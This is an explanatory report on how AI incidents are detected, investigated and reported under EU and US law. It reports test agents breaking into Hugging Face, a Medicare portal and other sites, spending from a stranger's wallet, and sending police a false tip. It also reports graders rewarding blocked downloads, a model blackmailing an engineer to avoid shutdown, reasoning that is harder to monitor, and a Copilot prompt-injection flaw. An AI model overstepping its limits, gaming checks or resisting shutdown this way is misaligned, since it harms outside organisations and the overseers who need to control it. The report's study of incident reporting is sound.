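| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
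| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports |

Detection was the slow part, taking 11 days from the start of the intrusion and more than seven weeks from the first warning sign. The leaders who responded to the July security incident didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Similarly, the FAA held most of the evidence before the Washington collision but didn't put it together.

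The later steps were quick. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert and published a report 38 days after it; aviation rules allow 30 days for a preliminary report. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity without OpenAI's help, and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI then withdrew the research model that had led the attack, paused some training and isolated its tests more strictly. It now requires automatic monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, during training or testing. On 27 June, staff had looked at an alert and let the evaluation continue. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

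OpenAI says that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitor by studying this incident, so the result mainly shows that OpenAI could catch a repeat, not how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

OpenAI had also left out many of ChatGPT's usual safeguards during the test. When it later reran the evaluation with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence about the risks of testing than about the risk to an ordinary ChatGPT user.

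Axios reports that two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's models broke into systems at three organisations, according to *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted both companies to check their own records, which would count as spreading the lesson, but they may already have been looking.

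### An investigation on the developer's terms

OpenAI asked two non-profits to examine the Hugging Face incident: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), includes the terms of the investigation as well as the findings.

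On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. These covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test had contributed. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how far the intrusion had gone or whether OpenAI's corrections would work. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the last six days before OpenAI noticed.

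OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The researchers stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents at work, most of them very long. Three people could not read them all in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and often accepted the agents' version of events, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the other model, which had run about 95% of the agents involved.

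The researchers were supposed to visit OpenAI only once, for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, and each time they substantially revised their account. By comparing two sets of records, they estimated that the final data covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves some credit for providing more data, but the revisions also show how much the findings depended on what the company chose to share. If the researchers had stopped after the first visit, they would have published a less accurate report without knowing it.

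In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI decided who investigated and what they saw, and would decide what to do about the findings. They accept that some of the limits may have had good reasons, such as the amount of work and the short time. The NTSB also relies on the companies it investigates, such as Boeing, but it chooses its own questions, can demand evidence and doesn't need their permission to publish facts. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed much deeper access for later investigations.

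OpenAI answered some of the excluded questions itself. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended, which may have strengthened the habit. No outsider has checked this finding as the three researchers checked the agents' actions. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the agents' exact instructions, which other developers would want if they tried to reproduce the behaviour.

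### Months before anyone noticed

In three other cases the developer took much longer to find out. The table gives the lag at each stage.

| Case in 2026 | Event | Developer noticed | Developer's role became public | Event to noticing | Noticing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8 July | 19 July | 21 July | 11 days | 2 days |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 23 September | Up to 54 days | At least 42 days |
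| Cryptocurrency payment (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | October | 2–3 months | 2–6 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days | 11 days |

The Medicare case has the best public record because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages after an Australian senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. An internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI discovered the incident while reviewing billions of training and testing runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

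OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, at least 29 days later, when it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, and confirming the flaw took five days. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then announced it (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026) and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

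Where OpenAI sent its report may partly explain the delay. OpenAI used the normal route for coordinated disclosure, even though its own agent had already exploited the flaw. An agency can reasonably queue a tip about a possible flaw, but it would presumably treat news of an actual break-in as urgent.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, on randomly chosen websites. The model reached a police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up eyewitness account. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification went to a police spam folder and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September.

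Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). According to Novaknown's dates, nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Checking the logs promptly could have brought the announcement forward by ten weeks, and faster reporting by 11 days at most. In the Medicare case, both steps were slow.

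The GPT-4o update affected hundreds of millions of people, who could see the problem and complain about it. By contrast, nobody was watching these agents as they worked, and the organisations they reached didn't know an AI agent was involved. The evidence was in the developers' logs, but it went unnoticed until someone checked them.

### OpenAI's published cases

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. It published six reports the same day, all on behaviour found during training or evaluation. A month later the total was 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months afterwards.

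In one of the June cases, the cryptocurrency payment in the table, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across someone else's digital wallet during a test and spent money from it to finish its task. In another June case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked it, and an automated grader then marked some of the agent's answers correct. If a training system rewards a result regardless of how the model got it, the model may do the same again. OpenAI has since improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended monitoring to all such evaluations and to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that relies on rewards.

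In the most recent case, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload false reports about an evaluation. OpenAI published the case within ten days, so detection may have become faster. But the list does not yet include any recent cases that take months to find, just as counts of drug withdrawals do not yet include recent drugs that will be withdrawn later.

The 19 cases can't be used to estimate a rate of misbehaviour either. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but it listed only the cases it found and chose to publish. Outsiders have found others. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Its evidence included public traffic statistics from Vanderbilt University, where agents had requested one news page tens of thousands of times. OpenAI had already acknowledged less serious targeting of other sites, but it had given details only of the attack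 on Hugging Face.

The reports describe what the agent did, which safeguards failed and what OpenAI changed, which helps other developers look for the same faults. But the reports are voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the AI transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

### Public incident databases

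People outside the companies mostly rely on databases built from news stories. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, was inspired by aviation's incident records. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors group reports about the same event. The database holds well over a thousand incidents, including self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests based on face recognition, and scams that use cloned voices.

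The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software. It scans the news, groups articles about the same event, and classifies each event as an incident, where harm occurred, or a hazard, where harm could have occurred. AI writes the summaries. This automation lets the monitor cover far more stories than a few editors could. It also includes some near misses, but only those that journalists reported.

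An incident record may contain little detail. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises reports from multiple developers that the model, which was in public use, had deleted important files without permission. The entry might well prompt someone to investigate, but its summary doesn't include the number of people affected, the number using the model, or the reason the model deleted the files.

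A journalist can interview a user who lost a database, but the evidence of what caused the loss is usually in the developer's logs and training records. In April 2025, journalists could report that GPT-4o had become overly flattering, but only OpenAI could connect the change to a new training reward based on users' ratings. An incident database built from news stories will also omit the cause unless the developer later publishes an explanation and someone adds it.

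The problem is worse because most coverage appears before anyone has investigated. The monitor's entry on the July intrusions, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dates from 31 July, nearly four weeks before the technical reports. Its classification of the event is based partly on an article's mention of agents escaping a controlled environment. According to the summary, the agents caused breaches at other companies, yet "no agents left OpenAI's network". A reader would need the later reports to reconcile these two claims.

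Press attention also distorts the numbers, as notoriety does with drug reports, and less visible harms barely appear. A million people in distress may talk to ChatGPT in a week without a single news story, and a press-based database could not have recorded the Medicare breach during the three months when the public didn't know about it.

There is little evidence that these databases have changed any AI product. Researchers use them to classify harms, and policymakers cite them as proof that harms occur. In a 2023 classroom study, Michael Feffer and colleagues found that working with the AI Incident Database made students more aware of how common and serious AI harms can be. That benefit is real but modest compared with a drug recall or a grounded fleet. In the published accounts of the cases above, the corrections started with users' complaints, security alerts or a developer's search of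 its own logs, not with a database entry.

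## What must AI developers report by law?

At the end of 2026, the law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to report few of the harms their products cause. European rules can cover the death of one person, while American state laws mostly cover disasters. Neither clearly covers what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that in May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents. New York's had not yet taken effect.

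| | EU, most capable models (Article 55) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | In practice, December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and policing | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
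| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under the Code of Practice | 2–15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | EU AI Office | National authorities or the AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator |
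| Near misses | No | No | One kind, involving deception | One kind, involving deception |
| Investigation | AI Office may investigate | Provider must investigate | Not required | Not required |
| Publication of individual reports | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), it also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it has a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same trigger as California's law.

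### Serious incidents in Europe

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" makes this definition fairly broad. If a chatbot persuaded a man with diabetes to stop taking insulin and he died, the death could count even though he made the decision himself.

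Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of these models must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on them.

The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but its Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and most of the largest developers have signed it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

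Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, whichever model they use. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption to critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate and correct the problem.

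Article 73 still formally starts on 2 August 2026, according to the *Article 73* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online guide to the Act. But in July 2026 the EU adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that delayed the rules Article 73 depends on, which classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for most uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Until then, Article 73 has practically nothing to apply to. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, as the National Law Review notes.

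The delay will have effects after 2027 too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless its provider substantially modifies it. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 73 for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

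The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the aims of reporting as detecting risks early, holding companies accountable, acting quickly and building public trust. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If OpenAI sold a high-risk hiring tool built on its own model, it would generally report a serious incident to the AI Office, which would pass the information to a national authority. If another company built a hiring tool on the same model, that company would report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine reports sent to different parts of the EU system. Evidence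 about one faulty model could end up as scattered as the evidence about helicopters near Reagan National Airport.

### Critical safety incidents in the United States

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. In plainer words, they are:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a person dies or is injured as a result
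- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke this

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from one of a few listed sources, such as help with making a biological weapon. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, those deaths would not meet this definition.

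Only the fourth kind can include a near miss. New York's final law copies California's definition. An earlier version used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the change added some events that come before any harm.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California, which may help if an employee or outside researcher sees something the developer misses. The state keeps these reports out of its public records, but from 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. By comparison, the FDA now updates its public database of drug reports daily.

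### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody was injured, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The deception category comes closest, but breaking into another company's servers doesn't meet it without evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

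It is disputed whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but companies can also report incidents voluntarily. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach caused any of the four harms in the EU AI Act. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

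The Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which fits the Hugging Face case well. But a voluntary code can't add a fifth harm to the Act. To bring the breach under the Act itself, a lawyer would probably have to argue that compromising a company's systems was serious harm to property.

Whether the Act applied to the test is also disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the breach. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but that exception was written for planned trials. If a carmaker's prototype crashed through the fence of a test track and hit a house, few people would call the crash a private experiment. It is unclear how the Act treats the AI equivalent.

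### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion ended. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

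Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although several accounts from October and November, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describe this as an investigation. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter expected proceedings to open in December or January. They said the breaches could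 count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be one way around the testing exemption. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

OpenAI also sent the Commission a report on a separate incident in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes allegations that thousands of OpenAI agents ignored instructions and took control of a German website.

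An investigation by the AI Office would mainly determine whether a company broke the rules. It could also find out why the agents behaved as they did, but GovAI notes that the EU system requires neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons. The office that receives a company's reports can also fine that company. Aviation separates receiving reports from imposing penalties because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA. A developer that reports a doubtful case to the AI Office has no safe harbour, and other developers will see what happens to OpenAI.

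### Washington's voluntary practices

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI agent's escape, according to Fischer and Presta. The main federal law against computer crime is also of little help when an agent acts without instructions, because prosecutors have to prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This demand doesn't create a legal duty by itself. The task force then asked Emil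 Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government.

Days later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They cover standards, intelligence and cybersecurity respectively. The document calls advanced AI "super intelligence" and gives two definitions:

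- A control incident is a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaks through rules or safeguards meant to keep it to its task or under human oversight.
- A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. So if a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the result is not primarily a control incident. An event can count as a control incident even if it happens during training and affects nobody outside the company.

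The Hugging Face breach easily fits this definition. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents breaking the limits set for them. Those actions were either a control incident or a near miss, depending on how significant they were. If OpenAI had been following these practices then, it would have had a reason to alert the government about six weeks before the intrusion. However, the agencies have left a common severity scale for later work, so each company still has to decide what counts as significant.

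Congress has not passed a law on AI incident reporting. In 2024 a House committee approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have directed NIST to add AI flaws to its vulnerability database and consider a voluntary reporting process. The bill expired when that Congress ended. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require federal evaluation of advanced models, so it mainly aims to find dangers before release.

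### Telling the people affected

The deadlines in the EU and state laws are for reporting to a regulator. None of them requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems the developer's agent broke into. The federal practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary.

Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The Australian government began preparing stricter AI rules after the breach. Fischer and Presta also report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

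Even a strict reporting deadline helps only after a developer has noticed the incident. In the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a 72-hour deadline would have cut at most eight days from the 83 that passed before the public found out.

### Narrow or wide triggers?

The main argument for narrow triggers is that broader ones would produce too many reports. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If OpenAI filed one report for each such user every week, it alone would send about 62 million reports a year, 35 times as many as the EU's drug database received in 2025. Few of those reports would describe harm that the chatbot had caused, and officials could easily miss the ones that did.

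Writing reports also takes up the time of engineers who may still be dealing with the incident. The reports can contain trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, or details that would help an attacker get around its safeguards. Hoefer adds that a candid report may explain what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is as useful to someone suing the company as it is for preventing the next incident.

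The main argument for wider triggers is that narrow ones may produce almost no reports. According to Fischer and Presta, no agent's escape has yet clearly met the American states' threshold. Under a similar rule in aviation, airlines would report crashes but hardly any of the close calls that come before them. Such a rule misses evidence like the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June.

The objection that there would be too many reports is strong for conversations but weak for agents that escape their limits. OpenAI had published only 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, and a regulator could read ten times as many. A developer could report totals for conversations instead of individual cases. Drug companies already send their less urgent reports in batches.

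Confidential reporting would address most concerns about trade secrets, and California already keeps its reports confidential. Lawsuits are a harder problem, because protecting a report from the courts may also keep the injured person from learning what happened. Wei and Heim treat mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate choices, so a law could require companies to report the worst events and still give them a protected way to report other events.

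### Harms that nobody has to report

This table applies the definitions to harms that have happened or could easily happen. Apart from the California officials' view of the Hugging Face breach, the answers are interpretations of the definitions, not official decisions.

| Event | EU rules for the most capable models | State laws | Federal voluntary practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed | No, according to California officials | Yes |
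| Claude sends police a false murder tip | Probably not | No | Probably |
| A coding agent deletes a user's files without permission | Only if the loss is serious | No | Probably |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide | Yes, if it contributed to the death | No | No |
| A flattering update encourages delusions | Only if someone's health suffers seriously | No | No |
| A chatbot makes a lonely user more isolated | Probably not | No | No |
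| A wrong answer about tax leads to a €300 fine | No | No | No |

The American rules therefore target catastrophes and agents that escape control, and they leave out nearly everything that goes wrong in an ordinary conversation. No rule in the table requires a developer to report, as an AI incident, that someone lost a little money or became more dependent on a chatbot. One such harm may be minor, but a model with hundreds of millions of users can cause it very often. Other laws cover a few particular harms. For example, EU privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data.

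Even where European law covers a suicide, the developer has to report it only if it accepts that its model may have contributed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that took the same view of a European case might conclude that it had nothing to report. Drug companies, by contrast, must report serious reactions even when they doubt that the drug was the cause.

Without such reports, outsiders have to use news stories to estimate the harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which American users sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Only six were about individual people, so nearly all of that total came from entries that each covered many conversations.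 The true number could be higher.

A 2025 California law will require operators of companion chatbots, from July 2027, to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will rise if more people use the chatbots or if the software gets better at detecting distress. It won't include conversations in which a chatbot failed to detect that someone was in danger.

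## What makes a general-purpose model harder, or easier, to learn from?

Any count of harm from a general-purpose model can rise simply because more people use it, as California's count of crisis referrals can. An investigator also has to work out which part of a product went wrong, sometimes after the developer has replaced the model. But a chatbot can leave a complete record of what it wrote, and an investigator can often run the same model again.

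### Counting harms

Two models can cause harm at the same rate but have very different report rates. Suppose models A and B each cause a certain harm 20 times per million conversations. Over a billion conversations, A causes 20,000 harms, and over 20 million, B causes 400. If A's users report only 1% of harms, perhaps because the app hides the report button, and B's users report 10%, there will be 200 reports about A and 40 about B. That is 0.2 reports per million conversations for A and 2 per million for B, so B looks ten times as dangerous as A.

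The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harms per conversation × share of harms reported

As with drugs, the number of reports and the amount of use aren't enough to calculate how often a model causes harm, because the share of harms that get reported is unknown. Researchers could estimate that share by thoroughly searching a sample of conversations for harms and checking how many had been reported, much as hospital studies did for drug side effects. Disproportionality analysis can't replace this estimate, because it doesn't give a rate.

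Mengesha and colleagues' 2026 framework separates exposure from harm. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period, then estimates the change in exposure and in harm from one period to the next. If exposure and harm per use are both rising, the problem is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, the problem is "mitigating", even though total harm may still be growing.

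Their main example is conversations in which American users sought support over suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |
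| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The estimates suggest that the average conversation became safer while the number of bad ones grew by 1.6 million. Counting only the database entries would make it look as if chatbots had become far more dangerous.

These estimates are rough. The researchers took OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning and applied it to all chatbots in both years. They based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's results for challenging conversations, which probably exaggerates the share in ordinary ones. A constant bias largely cancels out when comparing years, so the trend is more reliable than the totals. Even so, they put the probability that the trend is "mitigating" at only 59%, with 10% for "escalating" and 32% for a trend too unclear to classify.

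Comparing whole years also hides short episodes. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users was in use for about five days, too short to change an annual total much. Deliberate misuse is even harder to track, because criminals don't report how many people they tried to deceive. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend for deepfake scams or cyberattacks.

A conversation may also be the wrong unit for measuring exposure, because a teenager's exchange of several thousand messages with a chatbot counts the same as a request for a pancake recipe.

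### Finding the cause

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a parent to give a child ten times the right dose of a medicine. The wrong answer could look identical in each of these cases:

| Source of the fault | What might have happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It learned a wrong dose in training | Training records; reruns of the model alone |
| System prompt | The pharmacy told it always to give a number, even when unsure | The prompt in use that day |
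| Product around the model | The pharmacy's software supplied the leaflet for another medicine | A log of what the software sent to the model |
| User | The parent typed 150 kg instead of 15 kg | The conversation |
| Tool | The dose calculator failed, and the model guessed | The calculator's output and error messages |

The developer would have to correct the first fault, but the pharmacy could correct the second itself. Even a user's mistake can lead to a better product, since the pharmacy could also make the app flag an unlikely weight.

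*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the records an investigator would need when an agent causes harm. Developers, and companies that run agents, would log every input and output of each component, including the web pages the agent read, the reasoning it wrote and the actions it took. They would also record the model's exact version and settings, and any changes to its training and software. For each tool, they would record what it allowed the agent to do, any errors, and its state before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket. An incident report would include the model version and a log with private details removed, and investigators could ask for the rest.

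The paper uses a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant to show what happens without these records. The flaw, which got a CVE number in 2025, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. The public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or distinguished them and followed the hidden ones anyway. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Microsoft's patch fixed the cause.

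Ordinary users know even less. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses complaints that Claude was secretly sabotaging people's projects, especially in machine learning. Anthropic had openly limited some of the latest model's AI research skills during training. For an earlier model, Fable 5, it had announced safeguards that would weaken such work without telling the user, then abandoned them after criticism. Another possible explanation is that the model did more than the user asked. Someone looking at broken code can't tell which explanation is right. Asking the model doesn't settle it, and Breunig warns that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

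Harm often has more than one cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

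A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the view that the models were partly at fault. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so there was no configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. However, the testers in all these cases had switched off the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's public models, so the nine runs don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

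### When the model changes

Every infant who received RotaShield got the same vaccine, so each new case added to the evidence about one product. ChatGPT keeps the same name when it gets a new model, system prompt or memory feature. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of conversations about self-harm until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October onward. A study of conversations from spring 2025 would have been out of date for most users by that autumn.

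Slow harms are especially hard to trace to a particular version of a model. Someone who becomes steadily more isolated over a year of talking to a chatbot may have used four models, and the harm may have come from one of them or from all four.

A lesson can also stop working because people start using models differently. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. That had been enough when people mostly chatted with Claude. But when Claude 4 acted as an agent in fictional test scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this gap in the safety training was the main cause.

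Methods of investigation can become outdated too. Investigators often read the reasoning a model writes while it works, although that reasoning never fully reflected how the model reached its answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers can study the activity inside the model instead, but they need much deeper access.

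### Four ways to repair a model

Developers can correct a model's behaviour in several ways, but the quicker ones generally leave the underlying fault in place. The times for filters and retraining in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | What it changes | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Also restores the earlier version's faults |
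| New system prompt | The standing instructions | Hours | The model may not always follow it |
| Filter | Blocks some requests or answers | Hours to weeks | Misses some harmful text and blocks some harmless text |
| Retraining | The model itself | Days to months | May work only in situations like those in the training |

Rolling back an update is the most predictable repair because people have already used the earlier version. But it can remove only faults that the update introduced. If a model has encouraged delusions since its first release, restoring an earlier version won't fix the problem.

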